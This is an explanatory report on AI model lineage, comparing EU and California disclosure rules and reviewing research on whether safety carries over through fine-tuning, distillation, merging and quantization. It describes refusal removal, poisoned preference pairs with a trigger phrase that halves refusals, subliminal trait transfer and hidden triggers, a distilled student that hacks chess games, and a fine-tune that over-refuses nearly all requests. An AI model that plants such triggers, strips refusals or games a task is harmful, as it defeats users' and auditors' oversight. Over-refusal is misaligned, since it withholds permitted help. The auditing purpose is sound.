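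Quantizing a model normally involves no training, so it wouldn't reach the threshold. Merging is harder to classify. Averaging two sets of weights takes almost no computing power, but when the European Commission assesses whether a model poses systemic risk, it counts the compute used to train all the merged weights. The guidelines don't make clear whether the same rule applies to modifications. If it does, someone who merged two models trained with equal amounts of compute would be well over the threshold, even if they did the merge on a laptop.

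They also apply to each developer's modification separately. Three developers in a row could each add 20% of the original model's compute and produce a very different model without any of them becoming a provider. A company can also become a provider without training anything. If the original developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product for that market takes over the provider's duties.

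### What the public summary has to name

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form that providers must fill in, which covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. A modifier who has become a provider describes only the data used for the modification, names the original model under "Model dependencies" and links to its summary if there is one. This is close to a mandatory `base_model` field, but it applies only to the few modifiers above the threshold.

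Providers must name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. They can describe the rest in general terms. If the developer in the example had used 5 trillion tokens of public text and become a provider, the cutoff would be 150 billion tokens, while `preference-pairs-60k` has only 60 million. Preference datasets are so much smaller than pretraining datasets that hardly any would reach 3%, however much they affected the model's behaviour.

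The rules for private data are looser still. Providers don't have to name datasets licensed from rightsholders, and must list other private datasets only if they are publicly known. They report the total amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes such ranges for replacing precise information about the data's size, composition and provenance.

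The template is more useful for identifying teacher models. A provider that creates synthetic data from another model's outputs to train its own model must name any general-purpose model it used that is available on the market. The instructions mention distillation and "AI feedback through reinforcement learning", so this probably includes some models used as judges. A provider that used Qwen3 32B as Ai2 did, both to write answers and to score the new model's attempts, would have to name it. But the form requires only the model's name, so readers wouldn't learn whether it was used to write answers, score attempts or both.

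A developer who downloads a ready-made dataset reports it as public data, not as synthetic data. Anyone who tuned a model on UltraFeedback could therefore leave out GPT-4, which supplied the scores. They also wouldn't have to name UltraFeedback if it fell below 3%. The synthetic-data section excludes models that only clean or enrich data, which seems to exempt the filter in the running example. A provider need only give a general description of the human labels it commissions.

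### Disclosures and enforcement so far

July's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. But on August 2 the Commission still gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin published a count of the available summaries, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It found that many were hard to find, sometimes on help pages separate from the model's other documentation. The lab evaluated 38 of the 39, and the average grades were mostly C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. None listed the websites the provider had crawled, although the template explicitly requires the main ones. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a regularly updated collection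 of web pages, without saying which version. Answers about synthetic data were also vague.

Only one summary came from a Chinese company, MiniMax. This affects developers elsewhere, because so many other models are built from Chinese models or trained with them as teachers or judges. A European company that trained a Qwen model heavily enough to become a provider could name that model under "Model dependencies", but AIAL found no summary from Alibaba for the company to link to.

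The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including developers that had not published the training-data form. The Commission can fine companies that ignore repeated requests. The maximum fine for breaking the rules for general-purpose AI is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

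### Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover models?

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to prepare a software bill of materials (SBOM) from December 11, 2027. The SBOM must be machine-readable and cover at least the product's top-level dependencies. Manufacturers don't have to publish it, but they must give it to the authorities on request.

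The Act doesn't specify whether model weights belong in an SBOM. It defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code", and one could reasonably argue that weights, being tables of numbers, aren't code, though the library that loads them clearly is. A cautious manufacturer would list both, especially since a model file in the pickle format can contain executable instructions.

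Even then, an SBOM limited to top-level dependencies could list `helper-7b-dpo` without mentioning `open-7b-chat`. It would also omit datasets, teachers and judges, because they aren't components of the finished product. The Act also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would cover most hobbyists' uploads. It may affect lineage mainly indirectly, if manufacturers start asking their suppliers where a model came from.

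### California's AB 2013

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to generative AI systems and services released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. It has no compute threshold and no general exemption for small developers or open models. Anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use counts as a developer, and substantial modification expressly includes fine-tuning that materially changes how the system works or performs. The law therefore seems to cover `helper-7b-dpo`, if Californians can use it, but probably not a quantized copy that behaves almost exactly like its parent. Someone who uploads only weights might argue that they haven't released a "system or service".

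*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces both the Californian and the EU rules partly to academics who wanted data disclosures to work like nutrition labels. California requires developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. The California rule has no 3% cutoff, so it also covers small preference datasets.

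Developers must describe the types of labels in their data but not who or what assigned them. They must also disclose whether they used synthetic data, but they don't have to name the model that generated it. The synthetic-data requirement may not cover distillation, because the law defines synthetic data as artificial data that shares statistical characteristics with some "seed data", and a teacher model's answers to a list of prompts don't obviously fit that definition. The law doesn't expressly require a fine-tuner to name the parent model. It also sets no penalty of its own, so state prosecutors would probably have to rely on general consumer-protection law.

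The table applies all three laws to a model like `helper-7b-dpo`. The EU column assumes that the model's developer has become a provider, though a real DPO run would not make the developer one.

| Fact about the model | EU public summary | Cyber Resilience Act SBOM | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Named | Probably not | Not expressly required |
| Public preference dataset | Named only if above 3% | No | Source or owner |
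| Teacher that wrote the answers | Named if the developer generated the data and the teacher is on the market | No | At most, that the data is synthetic |
| Judge | Probably named on the same conditions | No | Types of labels only |
| Filter | No | No | Whether and why the developer cleaned the data |

None of the laws requires a developer to record which model or person made each preference judgment. A licence may separately require the developer to credit the parent model, but that is a matter between the developer and the licensor.

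### How much to ask of small modifiers

The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the one-third threshold as a balance between innovation and regulation, and accepts that it exempts most fine-tuning. There is a good case for this exemption, because a student who tunes a model over a weekend shouldn't face a law written for companies that can afford a €15 million fine. Applying the full EU form to every derivative on the Hub would also produce millions of summaries, and most would probably be boilerplate if even the largest developers average a C.

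Compute is also a reasonable measure for one of the law's main purposes, to help copyright holders find out who used their work. The European Commission argues that a modification above the threshold will have used a significant amount of data. By the same logic, 60,000 preference pairs are unlikely to contain much copyrighted text compared with trillions of tokens from the web.

But compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In the last section's example, 600 planted pairs could teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests while barely changing the compute used. The exemption also applies where records are already worst, because most of the Hub's blank parent fields probably belong to small derivatives that the EU rules will never cover.

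A much shorter disclosure duty would answer most of the objections about cost. Modifiers could state the exact version of the parent model, the tuning datasets, and any models they used to write or judge the data. They know all this when they upload the model and could type it in a few minutes. The duty would be harder to enforce against anonymous uploaders, so it might work better as a requirement for the hubs. They could refuse to publish a model until the uploader provided this information, though they still couldn't tell whether it was true.

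The European Commission expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute, and says its approach may change. With growth in compute alone, the rules would cover more projects like Composer 2, but a DPO run on 60,000 pairs would remain exempt.

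## What a model's ancestry says about its safety

A developer could disclose every parent, dataset and judge behind a model without showing that the model is safe. A buyer wants to know whether the model refuses dangerous requests, whether it also refuses harmless ones, and whether it has hidden unwanted behavior inherited from its ancestry. How much of this passes from parent to child depends on how the child was made from the parent.

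### Fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the new training examples were harmless. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite this result along with evidence that people can cheaply remove refusals on purpose. They conclude that we can learn little about a base model's derivatives by evaluating the base model. They argue for limits on who can download the most capable models, and the evidence of deliberate tampering supports their case well. Their conclusion seems too strong for ordinary fine-tunes, since many public ones score close to their parents on safety tests.

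The most useful numbers come from a November census in *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026). The researchers searched the Hub for recent text models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and picked four base models with many derivatives, about 2,700 in total. A keyword filter cut these to about 1,300. A language model then checked whether each README described the model's task, training method, data and safety, and the researchers chose a varied set by hand from the top scorers. The final panel has seven derivatives from the Llama 3.2 1B family and four from Qwen3 1.7B.

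They tested every model on 15 public benchmarks covering four areas: refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, and general ability. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. The table shows how many points out of 100 each model lost before any repair, compared with the official instruction-tuned model in its family, so a negative number is an improvement.

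| Model | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Llama family** | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B (base) | 17.5 | 34.5 | −3.5 | 13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 14.2 | 29.9 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | 5.7 | −4.3 | 1.7 | 12.0 |
| Abliterated | 1.9 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| code-instruct | 3.1 | 2.1 | −12.6 | 12.4 |
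| Vikhr-Instruct | −6.2 | −11.6 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | 2.0 | −16.2 | −10.3 | 9.9 |
| **Qwen family** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | 13.5 | 15.8 | 9.0 | 16.9 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | −0.5 | 4.3 | 23.0 | 13.6 |
| hh_harmful | 2.7 | −2.9 | 18.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | −18.5 | −8.2 | 29.7 | 0.6 |

Eight of the 11 derivatives got worse at refusing harmful requests, but only two lost more than 10 points. Han and Takahashi report an average loss of 4.9 points for the Llama family. That average includes Llama-3.2-1B, which is the official instruct model's ancestor from before instruction tuning, not a derivative. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points.

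Aegis-SFT-DPO accounts for most of the remainder, and without it the average falls to about 1.3. This model's losses are so similar to the base model's that its developer may have started from the base. If so, it never had the instruct model's safety training, and the table compares it with the wrong parent. Comparing its weights with those of both models could show which one the developer started from.

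The models' names and descriptions are poor guides to the results. Someone deliberately removed the refusals from Abliterated, yet it lost only 1.9 points on harmful requests, so either the removal had little effect or these benchmarks barely measure it. Qwen3-1.7B-FC looks much safer than its parent, but its over-refusal score shows that it refuses nearly all requests, harmless as well as dangerous.

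Similarity to the parent isn't a reliable guide either. Han and Takahashi compared the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing in each model and its parent. The two patterns were nearly identical for Sushi-Coder, even though it had one of the largest losses in the study.

These figures can't show how often fine-tuning damages safety across the Hub, because the panel is tiny. The selection also favoured small models with unusually good documentation and deliberately included some unsafe ones. Uploaders who write careful READMEs may also train more carefully. The census is better evidence of how widely siblings can differ, since the 11 models range from a gain of 18.5 points to a loss of 14.2 on the same test.

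Some safety properties may last better than refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reviews attempts to filter dangerous material out of pretraining data. Removing whole fields of science or engineering seems to give more lasting protection than filtering for toxicity or for examples of refusal. A derived model can't easily recover knowledge its parent model never had, unless somebody trains it on that knowledge. The results depend on how well the filter works, and one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

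### Distillation and subliminal learning

A student model picks up habits visible in its teacher's text. In subliminal learning, first reported by Cloud and colleagues, it also picks up a trait that seems unrelated to the text. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) independently repeated the experiment. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out any answer that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model, without the animal instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it to name its favourite animal. For comparison, they trained a control student on numbers written by a model with no such instruction.

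In many cases, students named the animal their teacher favoured much more often than the control did. In a test with politicians, a Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Reading the data wouldn't have helped much in finding the bias, because a simple classifier could barely distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from the control's.

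The effect was weaker in Gemma than in Qwen and almost absent in Ministral, and a few Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's animal. Chess moves also carried the preferences, though less strongly than numbers did.

#### Why a shared base matters

In the original experiments, a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation. If the teacher and student begin with identical weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data can't increase the student's loss on the objective used to train the teacher. Training on the teacher's numbers therefore tends to pull the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved, even if that also changes the student's answers about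 owls.

Two models share a base only if they started from the same weights. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 apparently didn't, despite the shared name. Olmo 3 and the Qwen models it learned from don't share a base either, so this kind of transfer between them is less likely. A fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B that learned from another fine-tune of the same model would deserve more attention.

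Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found some transfer even between models with different bases, though it was much weaker. They also found that traits can cross between model families when a biased teacher answers ordinary questions instead of continuing numbers, apparently because subtle traces of the preference stay in the text after filtering. Within one family, a trait can pass even when the teacher only paraphrases someone else's text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), two of five animal preferences passed strongly through paraphrases that kept the original meaning.

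#### Does the training method prevent it?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and that it peaked at a medium adapter size. Feng and colleagues later showed that the peak came from using the same learning rate for every size. With a suitable rate for each, smaller adapters nearly always picked up more of the trait.

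After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher told to love cats, a student with the smallest possible adapter named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning therefore offers some protection, but only because it needs far more data before the trait appears. Methods that keep a student close to its starting weights made the transfer stronger, even though developers use them to prevent unwanted side effects.

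### Judges and preference data

A preference dataset can pass on a trait even if the biased model wrote none of it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) started with about 740,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5, a real preference dataset from the Allen Institute. They instructed a small OLMo model to be extremely sycophantic and measured how much the instruction increased its preference for the chosen answer in each pair. They then used the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs to tune five models with DPO. All five, including four unrelated to the OLMo model, became more sycophantic than when tuned on random pairs. Pairs selected in a similar way made models more likely to give malicious answers.

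The text and labels in these pairs were unchanged. The researchers were trying to plant a trait, whereas FsfairX selected pairs for UltraMix on quality, so the result doesn't show that ordinary filtering has this effect. But it is a good reason to list filters as dependencies, even those from a different model family.

Hu and colleagues also offer a program, SALVE, that an auditor can run on a dataset before training anything. It searches for a system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) that makes the dataset's answers as probable as possible. With number data from teacher models with a preference for one animal, 18 of 20 attempts produced a prompt naming the right animal. With the Tulu data, at least one of three attempts gave a recognizable description of the trait for almost every model, but other attempts found nothing useful, so a dataset may still carry a trait that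 SALVE fails to find.

A judge model can influence a student through its labels or scores alone. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral Qwen model wrote number sequences, and a second copy, told to love a particular animal, chose between them. Tuning the first model on those choices shifted its preference towards that animal, though the effect varied by animal.

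In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested the same idea in reinforcement learning. The student wrote numbers or invented words, and a judge with a favourite animal scored them. For comparison, a judge with a different favourite scored an identical student. The student picked up the judge's preference in 17 of 46 versions of the experiment. When Kim and Choi removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, the effect disappeared. Judges told to love rudeness or harshness also changed how a Qwen student described its own manner.

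These shifts were tiny. A typical one changed the relative odds of two animals' names by about 7%, and the animal that students named changed in only two versions. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with larger judges or judges from another model family. They also used the probability that the judge assigned to the text as its score, while developers more often ask a judge for a mark out of ten. For now, these results are a reason to record which model did the judging and whether it shares a base with the student, but they aren't evidence that Qwen3 32B passed anything harmful to Olmo 3.

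### Hidden triggers, merging and quantization

A behavior that appears only after a trigger is harder to detect than a general preference for owls, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model with the same base model then learned from the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. The rule also worked for names absent from the teacher's training.

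In another experiment, a teacher that cheated at chess by hacking the game passed some of this tendency to its student, again through numbers. The student tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

Both students learned from the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible next tokens at each position, whereas a downloaded dataset contains only the tokens the teacher chose. Dubiński and colleagues also passed on the French trigger through ordinary text, but this took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. A typical dataset of 60,000 examples therefore seems unlikely to transfer a complicated trigger by accident, at least by this route. Planting examples of the behaviour directly, like the 600 poisoned pairs in `preference-pairs-60k`, would be much easier.

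A parent model's test results may not carry over to a merged or quantized copy, even though merging and quantization involve no new training examples. Earlier studies that Han and Takahashi review found that pruning and other small changes to the weights can weaken safety training. A quantized copy will usually behave much like the original, but rounding errors might lead it to answer requests that the original only just refused. Liu and Tsai also showed that a dishonest publisher could hide deliberate changes among these errors.

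If one parent of a merged model has a trigger and the other doesn't, the average of their weights might respond to the trigger fully, weakly or not at all. Vo and colleagues leave open a similar question about how traits combine when a student learns from several sources, since they could fade, interfere or reinforce each other. An auditor who knows of a trigger in one parent should test the merge for it, even if the other parent passed every test.

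### What ancestry can tell an auditor

An auditor can use a model's ancestry to decide which tests to run on it and which models to recheck when someone finds a new flaw. But the auditor can't assume that a model will pass the tests its parent passed or have the same flaws. Every model in the table of Llama and Qwen models has close relatives with quite different scores.

Knowing a model's family can also help a company repair it. Han and Takahashi's main aim was to build a small patch for each family, made from the official instruct model and added to its derivatives without further training. The Llama patch improved the models' scores on harmful requests by about 8.5 points on average. The Qwen patch also improved these scores, but had larger side effects on over-refusal and general ability. A patch wouldn't fit a model with a different architecture, so a company has to identify the family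 before applying one, and then test the patched model.

### Auditing a preference-tuned model

Suppose a company wants to use `helper-7b-dpo`, the model from the earlier examples, to answer customers' questions. **The details and numbers in this audit are illustrative.**

#### The parent

The auditor hashes the downloaded weights and finds the same hash among the outputs in a signed training record. The starting weights listed in that record match the public copy of `open-7b-chat`. That model is therefore the attested parent, provided the auditor trusts whoever ran the training environment.

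`open-7b-chat` has no training record, and its `base_model` field is blank. A comparison with well-known models shows that its weights clearly match those of `open-7b-base`, which came out six months earlier. The link between the two models is inferred from this match.

The company plans to run the model in 4-bit form. Strangers have uploaded several quantized copies, but the auditor makes a new one from the verified weights. This takes little computing power and avoids having to investigate another source.

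#### The datasets and judges

| Link | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, `open-7b-chat` | Hash in the signed record | Attested |
| The parent's base, `open-7b-base` | Similar weights, earlier release | Inferred |
| Tuning data, `preference-pairs-60k` | Hash in the signed record | Attested |
| Source of the prompts | 58,000 of them appear in an older public dataset | Inferred |
| Model that wrote the answers | Named on the dataset's card | Declared |
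| Model that filtered the prompts | Named on the dataset's card | Declared |
| Judge | Card mentions only "AI feedback" | Unknown |
| The parent's own tuning data | Nothing published | Unknown |

The grades measure how sure the auditor can be that a link exists, not how safe the link is. In this case the best-documented dataset is also the most worrying, because its hash matches the version of `preference-pairs-60k` that contains the 600 planted pairs. The developer must therefore have trained the model before the publisher removed them.

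#### The tests

The auditor first runs the same tests on the parent and the child to see what the tuning changed, covering the four areas in Han and Takahashi's census. Over-refusal matters here because a customer-service model that turns away harmless questions isn't much use. The auditor also leaves out any benchmark questions that appear among the 58,000 older prompts.

The auditor bases the next test on the model's ancestry. The advisory about the planted pairs includes the trigger phrase, so the auditor sends each model 200 dangerous requests with and without that phrase.

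| Model | Refused without the phrase | Refused with the phrase |
|---|---:|---:|
| `open-7b-chat` | 188 | 187 |
| `helper-7b-dpo` | 186 | 94 |

The parent passes, and `helper-7b-dpo` would also have passed an ordinary safety test. The problem shows up only with the phrase, which the auditor would have had no reason to try without knowing about the dataset.

The judge is unknown, and judges can favour flattery, so the auditor also asks factual questions and checks how often each model changes a correct answer after the user disagrees. The child does this a little more often than the parent, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

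The auditor repeats the most important tests on the 4-bit copy with the company's planned system prompt, with the model's default prompt, and with no system prompt. If the company changes its prompt, it should run these tests again.

#### The unknown links

The company shouldn't use this version of the model, because any customer who learned the phrase could get around its refusals. The developer could repeat the DPO run on the corrected data, which would take little compute.

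The run has to be repeated anyway, so it would be sensible to deal with the unknown judge too. The auditor asks the dataset's publisher about the judge but gets no reply. The developer could then have a known judge, preferably one with a different base from the student, choose between the answers in the remaining 59,400 pairs. People should check a sample of its choices. This replaces the unknown link with a documented one, but the retrained model is another child and needs its own tests.

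The parent's unpublished tuning data is harder to replace. The company could choose a better-documented parent, such as one of the Olmo models, if it performs well enough. Otherwise, the decision should depend on what the model will be able to do. The gap may be acceptable if the model only drafts replies that employees read before sending. It would be much harder to justify if the model could issue refunds or open customers' accounts by itself. In either case, the company should keep the list of links, including the unknown ones, so it knows to retest the model if the publisher of `open-7b-chat` reveals its data or someone finds a flaw in a sibling.

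### Why not just test the model?

An engineer might object that tracing a model's ancestry only delays a test that the auditor could have run at the start. A model's behavior affects customers regardless of its ancestry. The census supports this view, since the models' descriptions and their similarity to the parent were both poor predictors of their scores. For an auditor with a limited budget, another thousand test prompts might be more useful than another week reading model cards.

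This is a good argument against replacing testing with tracing, but a weaker one against using both, because a test can only find behaviour that its prompts bring out. Nief and colleagues told a teacher model to love wolves, then trained a student model on numbers the teacher generated, using a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, but in 0.9% with Qwen's default system prompt. An auditor who used only the default prompt would have found nothing unusual.

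Vo and colleagues found a more extreme case when they traced a love of owls through ten generations of models. Each generation was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained only on numbers the previous generation had produced. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer, its students in 55.6%, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. When they removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation didn't mention owls in any of 180 answers.

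The students still had the trait, however. The researchers compared each student's internal activity with the original model's and found that, on every test prompt, it had shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. When they added a tenth-generation student's average shift to the original model's activity, that model began to mention owls, even without the system prompt. The students had apparently learned to express the preference only in the context they were trained in.

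The internal test required access to the teachers, because the researchers used them to work out which direction to measure. An auditor who didn't know the model's ancestors couldn't have built the test. The evidence covers only one harmless trait, one base model and three chains, two of which the researchers picked because their teachers produced plenty of usable data. It shows that a score of zero can be misleading, but not that dangerous traits survive for ten generations.

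Knowing the ancestry of its models also saves a company work after the first audit. If it learns that a dataset was poisoned, it can use the ancestry like a bill of materials to find the models that depend on that dataset.

Tracing won't help with a flaw that nobody has noticed in any related model, or with a parent model that a developer has successfully hidden. In those cases, the auditor has to rely on testing the model in as many realistic situations as the budget allows.
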